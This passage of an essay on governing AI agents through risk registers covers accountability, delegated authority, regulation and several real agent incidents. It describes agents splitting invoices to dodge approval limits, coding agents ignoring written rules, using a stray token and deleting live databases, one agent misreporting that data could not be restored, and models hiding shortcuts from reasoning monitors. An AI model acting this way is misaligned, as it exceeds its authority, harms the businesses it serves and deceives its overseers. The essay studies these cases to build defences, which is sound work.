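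| Identity team | Sees which credentials are in use, but not what each payment is for | Only for correct access | Can narrow or cancel the credential |
| Vendor | Knows about changes to the model, but not about the company's rules | Only under its contract | Can change or withdraw the model |

The vendor is the easiest to rule out as the risk's owner because it does not answer to the company's board, though it may owe the company compensation. The identity team can stop the agent within minutes, but by its standards nothing went wrong when the agent split the invoice, and the team has no basis for deciding whether a missing approval is worse than 2,000 late payments.

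The technical team has a stronger claim, since it can change how the agent behaves. However, managers may judge the team by how many invoices the agent completes without help, and an agent that splits invoices does well on that measure. Deciding how much delay to accept for an approval is also finance's responsibility.

That leaves the head of accounts payable, who already owns the forged-invoice risk in the sample row. Accountability is the hardest of the three requirements to move to somebody else, but the company can give the head of accounts payable the information and authority they lack. The technical team would have to notify them before changing the model version, instructions or tools, and the vendor's contract would have to require similar notice. The head of accounts payable would also need the power to suspend the agent without asking permission. If the company will not grant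 that power, the row should name a more senior person who has it, such as the finance director.

To be "constantly informed", the owner needs a short list of exceptions, such as payments to one supplier that add up to more than $10,000 in a week, because reading all 2,000 daily payments at one minute each would take more than 33 hours. Singapore's national guidance on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do at scale. It recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may have stopped checking.

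Related risks can have different owners. The identity team should own the risk of credential store theft, and the technical team could own the risk that a new model version fails its tests. Giving a single risk several owners is more dangerous. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility even between two executives, because splitting can dilute it.

PwC Singapore divides the work in much the same way for a system of three agents that drafts reports, according to a case study in IMDA's guidance. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, and a technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system monitors changes to the model, and users review each draft. The case study gives no results, and a poor draft is easier to correct than a mistaken payment. Still, the case study shows that one person can be accountable while others do most of the technical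 work.

### Authority written for posts

Many companies keep a schedule of delegated authority, which lists who may commit the company's money and up to what amount. It usually names posts instead of people, so that a new finance director has the same authority as the last one. An agent has no post, so the simplest solution is to treat its payments as those of the person it acts for.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. It also recommends recording each delegation and, in general, limiting it to a set period. The rule about permissions is sensible but does not account for speed. A clerk who handles 10,000 invoices a year processes about 40 on each of 250 working days. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, the clerk could send at most $400,000 a day, while the agent could send $20 million, 50 times as much. A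 schedule written for people can leave out daily totals because people work slowly. An entry for an agent needs a daily total, a total for each supplier, an expiry date and the post that granted the authority. It should also apply the limit to each invoice rather than each payment. The split invoice would then clearly be outside the agent's authority, although the payment system would still have to enforce the rule.

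An agent that serves several people can also undermine the separation of duties. If it works for both a purchasing officer who may only add suppliers and a clerk who may only pay them, it could add a supplier and then pay it. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems struggle with agents that act for several users with different permissions. Until those systems improve, the company could give each user a separate agent or require the agent to use only one person's authority for any one supplier.

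Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has turned part of such a schedule into a credential for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records, accept certain expenses and transfer up to a set total. Special hardware checks every action against these terms, blocks any that breach them and records the attempt. This description comes from the company and includes no test results. A similar credential would suit the invoice agent. The finance director could issue a weekly authorisation with a total, a list of approved suppliers and the most that each may receive without a person's approval.

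### When an agent passes work to another agent

Suppose the invoice agent has a backlog and starts four more agents to help. They do the same job for the same department, so the head of accounts payable still owns the risk. But if each agent has its own identity, as the national cyber agencies recommend, and each identity comes with a $500,000 daily cap, the five agents could together send $2.5 million a day. The cap should therefore apply to the combined payments of the invoice agent and all the agents it starts.

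Each agent can also have less authority than the one that delegated to it. An agent that only compares bank details with the supplier list does not need authority to make payments. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority generally not be transferable, so the invoice agent should have to request a narrow permission for its helper instead of passing on its own authority.

Ownership is harder to assign when the second agent belongs to another department. Say the purchasing department's agent maintains the supplier list. It accepts a forged letter with new bank details, and the invoice agent pays the fraudster. The head of purchasing should own the risk of false supplier records, and the head of accounts payable should own the risk of paying the wrong account. These are separate risks with separate controls: a check on the letter and a check before the first payment. Linking the two rows in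 the risk register would remind each owner to tell the other when a control changes.

IMDA suggests tying an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is tied to a supervising agent, an investigator could have to trace a chain of software, perhaps ending at an agent that the company has already retired. Every agent's record should therefore also name the person at the end of the chain.

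### Agents that monitor and audit other agents

Agents already do some second-line work. The risk and compliance team at a large financial institution uses an agent built by Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, to answer questionnaires about security and compliance. A task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, according to the company's case study in IMDA's guidance. Early versions gave wrong answers because they relied on expired documents. The developers added numerical checks, a map of the documents that excludes expired ones, and a language model that reviews each answer. The case study does not report how many errors remain.

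IMDA also recommends using agents to monitor other agents. This is compatible with the three lines model, because the IIA treats second-line work as part of management and never fully independent of it. A monitoring agent can be useful even if it misses some problems, as long as the risk officer knows roughly how many.

Internal audit has to meet a higher standard of independence. The auditors may use an agent to look for split invoices that runs on the same model as the invoice agent. It is independent on paper because it works for the head of internal audit, who answers to the board. But models tend to share errors, so the audit agent may accept the same excuse for a split invoice. A prompt injection in an invoice could also mislead both agents. If the technical team operates both, managers could change the audit agent's instructions without the auditors' knowledge, which would breach the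 IIA's requirement that audit work be free from interference.

The auditors can reduce these problems by keeping control of their agent's instructions and credentials. They should use a conventional program for anything simple arithmetic can detect, such as several payments against one invoice. They can also test their agent by hiding known cases among the records. If it finds all 60 planted splits, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of splits like those.

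Auditors who help to build an agent have a more familiar conflict of interest. If internal audit designed the invoice agent's approval checks last spring, it should not assure the board this winter that those checks work. Under the IIA's rules, a qualified third party would have to give that assurance.

### Does the model need to change?

Arguably, none of this requires a new model. The IIA defines internal audit as "individuals" and management as individuals, teams and support functions. Accounting software has never had a place in the lines, and an agent does not need one either. Whatever the agent does, the head of accounts payable manages the risk, the risk officer challenges that work and the auditor examines it.

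This defence is right about accountability. If an agent could occupy a line, staff could blame it for decisions that nobody had supervised. Extra lines would not help either. Schuett describes proposals for a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors, and for five "lines of assurance", but doubts that they improve on three. If agents did the checking in every line and all ran on one model, a fifth line could miss the same split invoice as the other four.

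The defence is weaker on whether people can still carry out their duties. A risk officer who spends 30 seconds on each of 500 daily alerts needs more than four hours to get through them and has little time to think about any one. The IIA's idea of independence also depends on reporting lines, access to information and freedom from bias or interference. It leaves out shared technology, which was reasonable when managers and auditors made their own judgements. The three roles can stay as they are, but auditors should now also establish whether an agent that checks another shares a model, instructions, data or an operator with it.

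### What supervisors and legislators expect

IMDA published the current version of its guidance in May 2026 and updated it in June. Under this guidance, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, are accountable for what the agents do. An example divides the duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The example leaves out internal audit, so a company that copied it would still have to add that third line. IMDA also advises companies to set out each side's obligations in vendor contracts, and to limit what an agent can do if the vendor will not provide adequate controls or logs.

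IMDA advises organisations to block actions by default when the people who approve them cannot be reached. This rule would prevent the split invoice if it applied to the full $14,000 invoice, but not if it applied to individual payments, because neither $7,000 payment required approval.

American bank supervisors have taken longer to deal with agents. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical and financial models. The new guidance, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*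 that banks must still deal with the risks despite the exclusion.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title uses the federal government's new term for AI. Under the framework, banks should identify how AI contributes to existing categories of risk, such as credit and operational risk, and examiners should not treat it as a separate category. This supports keeping agents in the ordinary register. The framework bases an agent's risk on its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has delegated to it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

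The OCC's framework has sections on accountability and internal audit. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank has named an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and whether it keeps a complete inventory. The framework doesn't require these, but a bank that cannot name an owner should probably expect questions. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

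The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is close to NIST's standard for a risk owner. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the system may pose a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not paying suppliers, so a company with an agent for each task could have these duties only for the recruitment agent. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

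An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law does not apply to companies that use agents. An outside auditor may therefore examine the developer of the invoice agent's model, but the company using the agent would still have to arrange its own audit of the agent's instructions, permissions and approvals.

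## Would a risk register have caught the incidents that have happened?

The invoice agent is an invention, and it is easy to write a good row about a failure one has made up. Real agents have now deleted databases and interrupted services, so their cases are a harder test. Companies rarely publish their registers. The test therefore has to be about what a competent risk manager could have written the day before each incident, from what people knew then. It consists of three questions:

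1. Would the manager have identified the risk?
2. Would its score have ranked it high enough for the company to act?
3. Would the usual response have prevented the loss?

The main danger in answering this question is hindsight. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they forget worries that looked just as serious but came to nothing. After the Amazon interruption described below, a senior employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The employee may be right, but was speaking with hindsight.

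Two rules reduce the problem. The row may use only facts that were available the day before the incident, and its description must have all four parts of a complete scenario. Without the second rule, almost any register would pass. The blog post *The AI Risk Register* (tianpan.co) suggests a row for an autonomous agent that acts under the company's credentials and causes a loss that customers can see. That row would cover every incident in this section but also thousands of others, so nobody could estimate its likelihood or choose a response.

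### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent. Lemkin said the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time and the agent had instructions to do nothing without his approval.

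The day before, a row in Lemkin's register might have looked like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The coding agent, which can write to the live database, runs a destructive command while working on the app, and the business loses its records of executives and companies. |
| Likelihood | Low (no known case involving an agent) |
| Impact | Moderate, or low if the backup works |
| Response | Keep the live database out of the agent's reach, and back it up |

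A manager would probably have identified this risk. Programmers deleted live databases by mistake long before agents existed, and the standard precaution is to do development work on a separate copy. A manager doesn't need special knowledge of language models to see that an agent with a programmer's access could make the same mistake.

It is more doubtful that the risk would have scored high enough to be kept. In the GovTech example, database deletion scored 4 for likelihood because of this incident. The day before, with no known case, it might well have scored 2, missed the threshold of 3 and been dropped.

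Whether the response would have worked depends on which one the manager chose. A manager used to human programmers might have counted the freeze as a control and rated the likelihood lower still. But the freeze was an instruction and evidently did not lock the database. Keeping the development database separate from the live one would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the two automatically. Before that, customers had to arrange the separation themselves or keep live data off the platform.

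The backup worked too. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. NDTV reported that Masad said customers can restore a backup with one click after an agent's mistake. An owner who had relied on the agent's account of the damage would have recorded a much larger loss.

### Two accounts of an interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, stopped working for some customers. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

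In a public reply, Amazon instead blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any other developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It neither confirmed nor denied in the reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. According to Engadget, the company also told reporters that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

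Each account leads to a different row.

| Column | If the Financial Times is right | If Amazon is right |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An agent with access to a live system deletes and rebuilds it in order to complete a change, and customers lose the service. | An engineer's role has more access than intended, a person or tool makes a harmful change with it, and customers lose the service. |
| Category | Agent failure | Access control |
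| Evidence for likelihood | Tests of the agent, and cases such as Replit's | Years of records of misconfigured roles |
| Likely owner | The team that uses the agent | The identity team |
| Response | A person approves every deletion | Narrower roles and regular access reviews |

The accounts are compatible. A four-part scenario can record the agent's choice as the source and the engineer's broad role as the condition that made it harmful. Only the category column requires Amazon to choose between them. If Amazon files the event under access control, a manager who later searches the register for agent failures will not find it. If Amazon files it under agent failure, the identity team may not check whether other engineers have the same role. A second category column or an "agent involved" tag would avoid both problems.

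The category also affects the likelihood estimate. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Even if that is true, the number of mistakes can rise with the number of changes, and Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Two careful risk managers could agree on the facts of that incident and still file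 it under different categories.

On either account of the December interruption, a manager could have identified the risk beforehand. Replit's deletion had happened five months earlier. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker had also planted code in Q Developer, another of Amazon's coding assistants, instructing it to delete data from customers' computers.

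The row would probably have ranked low, perhaps rightly. By Amazon's account, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. But the low rating would be wrong if the engineer's role could also have deleted something more important. Amazon has not published what else the role could access, and "broader than expected" suggests that the company had misjudged the role's access.

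The usual response is to have a second person approve changes to live systems. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the event, and this review would probably have prevented the interruption whichever account is right. But it depends on reviewers looking at what they approve. An anonymous Amazon engineer interviewed for *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) complained that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

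### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

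The agent had no credential of its own for deleting the data. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it allowed much more, including deleting the volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Farrant (2026) reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

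A competent manager at PocketOS might have written this row on 23 April.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | While working in the staging environment, the coding agent changes or deletes part of the live system by mistake, and rental companies cannot use the software. |
| Likelihood | Moderate (agents have deleted live databases at other companies) |
| Impact | Low (the agent has no key that can delete live data, and backups exist) |
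| Response | Written rules that forbid destructive commands |

The description and the likelihood are reasonable. A month earlier, Nolan had described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and database after a mistake in setting up a new laptop. Grigorev had let the agent both plan and carry out the changes. He later recovered the data with help from AWS.

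The impact entry rests on two false assumptions, one of which concerns the token. Crane writes that nothing in Railway's process for creating the token warned how much it could do. Railway partly agrees. In Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company describes four levels of access and admits that it was not obvious which one to choose. The token had the broadest level. Crane disputes that there was a real choice, saying that Railway's command-line tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Either way, PocketOS could have discovered what the token could do by trying it on an empty test volume. But it would have needed a reason to run that test, and NIST's warning about agents that find forgotten credentials came four months later.

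The other assumption concerns the backups. The day before the incident, Railway's public documentation already stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Anyone who had read this would have raised the impact score, because PocketOS's newest backup elsewhere was three months old. The staging environment, which kept the impact score low in the GovTech example, may also have been falsely reassuring.

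With a low impact, the row would probably not have led to any spending. A break-even calculation might have worked better than a score. Suppose that a daily backup with a second provider costs $3,000 a year and would cut the cost of a deletion from $150,000 to $30,000. The backup is worth buying if the likelihood of a deletion is higher than

$3,000 ÷ $120,000 = 2.5% a year

In April 2026, nobody knew the true likelihood of a deletion, but the manager only had to judge whether it was higher than once in 40 years, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

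The written rules did not stop the agent. By Crane's account, both Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked this particular deletion. A separate daily backup would not have prevented the outage, but it would have limited the loss to a day of bookings.

A waiting period would have helped as well. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly had no such window. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to direct requests. The tianpan.co post recommends recording how long each action stays reversible. For PocketOS, the correct entry would have depended on whether the agent used the website or sent the request directly.

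Railway later recovered all the data, but Crane did not yet know this when he wrote his account. The OECD keeps a collection of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry on Replit, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", and its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), refers to "significant data loss". A manager who takes impact figures from such a collection should check what happened afterwards.

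On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from the rental companies that used PocketOS, and the companies had no record of who they were. Any of these companies could have written a row about losing its booking software for a day, with a nightly copy of the bookings as the response. That row would have worked whatever the cause, even though none of them could have been expected to write one about Cursor, Railway or a misplaced token.

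### When the harm falls on another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Much of the harm fell outside OpenAI, just as the Salesloft Drift incident harmed that product's customers. If OpenAI had counted only its own losses as impact, a row about these tests could have ranked too low in its register. Hugging Face could have had a row about intruders, but it had no way to assess another company's tests.

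Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that a team at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour about a month earlier. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair, since many alerts lead nowhere. A risk register entry that stated in advance which signs would stop the tests would have left less to the judgement of the staff on call.

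### What so few cases can show

| Incident | Identified? | Ranked high enough? | Would the usual response have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably | Doubtful, with no known precedent | Yes for a separate database, no for a freeze by instruction |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Probably, in either category | Probably not, perhaps rightly | Probably, if the reviewer examined the change |
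| PocketOS, April 2026 | In outline, but not the token's reach | Probably not, because of two false assumptions | Yes for a narrower token, no for written rules |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly, from early signs | Unclear, since the harm fell on others | Unclear, since staff saw signs and continued |

In these cases, risk registers seem worse at ranking risks than at identifying them, but four incidents are far too few to establish a general pattern. Even if the usual response would have worked in all three cases with enough detail to judge, and those cases were a random sample, the true share of incidents it would prevent could be as low as 37%. At that rate, three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

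These incidents are not a random sample either. Journalists report on agents that delete databases, but have no reason to report on a company that recorded the risk in its register, bought a backup and had no incident. The three detailed cases also all involve coding tools, so they are weak evidence about agents that pay invoices or answer customers. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is a larger collection, with 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells data security products. As with CERT's insider cases, a longer list would supply scenarios but wouldn't show how likely they are.

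The Replit and PocketOS incidents still show that a written instruction does not reliably stop an agent whose credentials allow the action. If a company's register lists such an instruction as the only control for a risk, the company should rate the likelihood as if there were no control until it has tested the instruction.

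## What has to be kept beside the register?

The PocketOS row would have failed because its impact entry was based on the assumption that the agent had no key to live data. The company needed a separate record of its keys, what each one could do, and when somebody had last checked. Another column in the register would not have corrected the error.

NIST's risk detail record has room for such facts, but someone has to collect them. For an agent, they come mostly from access systems, tests and logs, and can change several times between reviews. A company can keep them in an agent inventory, a list of events that force a new assessment, a few indicators taken from logs, and a written argument that someone other than its author has tried to refute.

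### An inventory that gives the worst case

An agent inventory lists each of an organisation's agents with its owner, credentials, permissions and limits. The entry for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | A-07, supplier payments |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, who can suspend it |
| Task | Pay genuine invoices when they fall due |
| Model | Version fixed on 1 December 2026 |
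| Credential | One key that no other program holds; expires 31 March 2027 |
| Permissions | Submit payments; read the invoice mailbox, orders and supplier list |
| Hard limits | $10,000 a payment; $500,000 a day, including any agents it starts |
| Shared with other agents | Model, credential store, supplier list |
| Last test of the limits | 3 December 2026; the payment system refused payments above each limit |

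A hard limit is one that another system enforces whatever the agent does. An instruction to the agent does not count.

With this entry, a risk manager can work out the largest loss instead of guessing it. Suppose a clerk checks the agent's payments at nine o'clock every working morning. A fraud that starts just after Friday's check can run until Monday's. The cap resets at midnight, so the agent could use it up on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and again early on Monday:

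4 × $500,000 = $2 million

If the payment system suspended the agent whenever 24 hours passed without a check, a fraud could take at most two days' payment caps, or $1 million. But invoices would wait over the weekend unless somebody worked on Saturday and Sunday. In a November 2025 paper on agents, the World Economic Forum treats authority as a design choice, and the $1 million limit results directly from such choices.

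The calculation is only as accurate as the entry it uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents from the misconfigured security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems. An inventory of those exercises would probably have listed "no internet access" as a limit, which would have been wrong. To fill in the last field in the table, someone therefore has to try to break each limit and record the date.

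An inventory can also omit agents. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company can look for missing agents by comparing the inventory with the keys in its access system. If the system has issued 230 keys to software and the inventory accounts for 200, someone should find out what the other 30 are for. This check will not find agents that employees run in their own accounts, but bills from model providers may help find those.

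People forget to update inventories of agents, so the software that starts an agent should write as much of the agent's entry as it can. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a system that records each agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and configuration when it starts, then keeps a journal of its actions, its tools and any human decisions. The paper illustrates the system with an agent that answers customers' emails, but does not test whether the records prevent harm. It is unclear whether anyone has compared losses at companies with and without inventories.

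Cheng and colleagues give a sample log in which a language model decides whether the condition for asking a person has been met. The model decides correctly, but if the agent handles money, a program with fixed rules can check a payment limit more reliably, since that takes only arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues allow for both kinds of check.

### Events that make a row out of date

The row on forged invoices is due for review in March. If the model provider replaces the model in January, then for two months the row will describe an agent the company no longer uses. The company can avoid this by agreeing in advance which events require a new assessment.

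| Event | What it may change | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | How often the agent fails | Repeat the tests |
| New tool, credential or permission | The largest loss | Recalculate it from the inventory |
| Another team starts to rely on the agent's output | The rows for shared causes | Tell the owners of those rows |
| A control changes, or the person who operates it leaves | Residual risk | Test the control again |
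| A serious incident at another company | Any assumption the two companies share | Check that assumption |

The last event would have helped PocketOS. After reading about Grigorev's deleted database, someone there could have looked up what happens to backups when a storage volume is deleted.

Software can enforce the first two triggers. The payment system could reject requests from any agent whose model version or list of tools differs from its inventory entry. A credential that expires every three months has a similar effect, because whoever renews it can require a new assessment first.

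Each repeat of the tests needs many runs, because a small set can easily miss a moderate change in the agent's behavior. The agent split invoices in three of its first 50 test runs, or 6%. Suppose the company reassesses the risk if a later set of 50 produces seven or more splits. If the true rate is still 6%, this false alarm happens only about 3% of the time. But if a new model has doubled the rate to 12%, the company will notice only about 39% of the time. With 200 runs and a threshold of 19 splits, the false alarm rate stays at about 3%, and the company catches the doubling about 89% of the time. Test runs cost little compared with staff time, so the company should probably do 200.

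A trigger also has to be a fact that people can recognise when it happens. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviews parts of them. One part covers models that automate research and development, for which Anthropic had set an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Two organisations could therefore look at the same models and disagree about whether they had crossed it. A trigger such as "the provider has changed the version number" leaves much less room for disagreement than "the agent has become much more capable".

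Triggers cannot replace regular reviews, because some risks build up without any single event. For instance, invoices may grow larger over a year, or more teams may copy one agent's instructions. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. The invoice agent therefore needs both the list of trigger events and the March review date.

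### Key risk indicators from logs

A key risk indicator is a measurement someone watches because a change in it signals that a risk is rising. The company already has the data for several of these indicators.

| Indicator | Why a rise matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that receive over $10,000 in a week without approval | The agent may be splitting invoices | A split may last longer than a week |
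| Requests that the payment system refuses | The agent may be looking for a way round a limit | The number falls if it finds one |
| First payments to new bank accounts | Forged invoices may be getting through | Real suppliers change banks too |
| Payments since the last human check | A fraud has had longer to run | The clerk may check carelessly |

Any of these indicators can mislead when read alone. For example, if refusals, the second indicator, fall from 30 a week to two, the agent may have learned to send large invoices to a person or to split them into smaller ones.

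Logs also help only if people search the right ones. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The search missed a set of exercises in which models also turned out to have access, and the fourth incident was in that set. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that a first pass flagged. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic. Few companies could afford a search that large, but at a company of any size, an indicator that covers only the agents already under suspicion will miss the others.

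### When the indicator improves and the risk gets worse

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may serve as an early warning. If the invoice agent writes that it will send two payments to stay under the limit, a monitoring program can raise an alert before any money moves.

Google found by accident that training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable signal of its behaviour. In one training run, described in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

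According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

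Suppose the invoice agent changed in the same way, and the company counted split invoices by reading the agent's reasoning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split invoices | 100 | 126 |
| Splits the agent does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Splits the company counts | 89 | 80 |

The manager would report a 10% improvement while the number of splits rose by 26% and the number that nobody saw quadrupled.

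A company that only uses agents does not train the model, but it may create a milder version of the problem. If staff keep rewriting the instructions until the alerts stop, they could end up with an agent that still splits invoices but no longer writes about it. They can guard against this by checking the alerts against something the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's record of payments to each supplier. It would also help if the people who adjust the instructions had no target for reducing alerts.

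### Estimates that update themselves

Some researchers want software to turn these signals into a running estimate of risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as the expected harm from an AI system over a set period. This is the register's exposure calculation, added up over every possible outcome ω, with L(ω) for the harm and p(ω) for the probability:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

CENTRY cannot observe either quantity directly. It infers changes in risk from the difference between what an AI system was expected to do and what it did, in a repeating cycle. Applied to the invoice agent, the cycle might go like this:

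1. **Predict:** the software forecasts 40 payments above $9,000 this week.
2. **Surprise:** it counts 90 and measures how unusual that is.
3. **Explain:** it estimates which hidden source of risk could account for the difference.
4. **Learn:** it updates its estimates and its rules for responding, which may include switching the agent to another model.

The explanation divides the risk among data, hardware and model:

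R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

This division fits the split invoice badly. The formula has no term for an absent approver or a badly designed limit, so the software might attribute the extra payments to the model, and the company might replace the model instead of adding the second approver it needed. Banerjee and Raju call the formula a deliberately restricted first approximation and note that users can add terms for human oversight, external tools, the setting and interactions among AI systems. Those terms would matter most for an agent with delegated authority.

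The paper also proves limits on false alarms and detection time, but each proof depends on stated assumptions, and the method is demonstrated only on an illustrative example. For now, a company would do better to use a simpler idea from the research that Banerjee and Raju review, in which an automatic checker labels everything and people label a small sample to correct the checker's estimate. Suppose a checker flags 300 of the agent's 60,000 monthly payments (0.5%) for a wrong cost code. A clerk then examines 600 random payments and finds six with wrong codes (1%), only three of which the checker had flagged. Applying the clerk's 1% to all 60,000 payments gives a better estimate of 600 wrong codes a month.

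Sampling works only for common problems. If the agent sends a wrong amount once in 100,000 payments, a clerk who checks 20 a day will find one about every 14 years.

### A written argument with an outside reviewer

Numbers cannot capture a company's reasons for believing a risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written these reasons down as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have started to do something similar. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the argument, METR reviewed it independently, and the company published both reviews.

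The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* supports its case on misalignment with eight main claims. Three of these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The report then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

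Anthropic also raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A register would show this as a one-word change, but readers can see which claim became weaker from the argument behind the rating.

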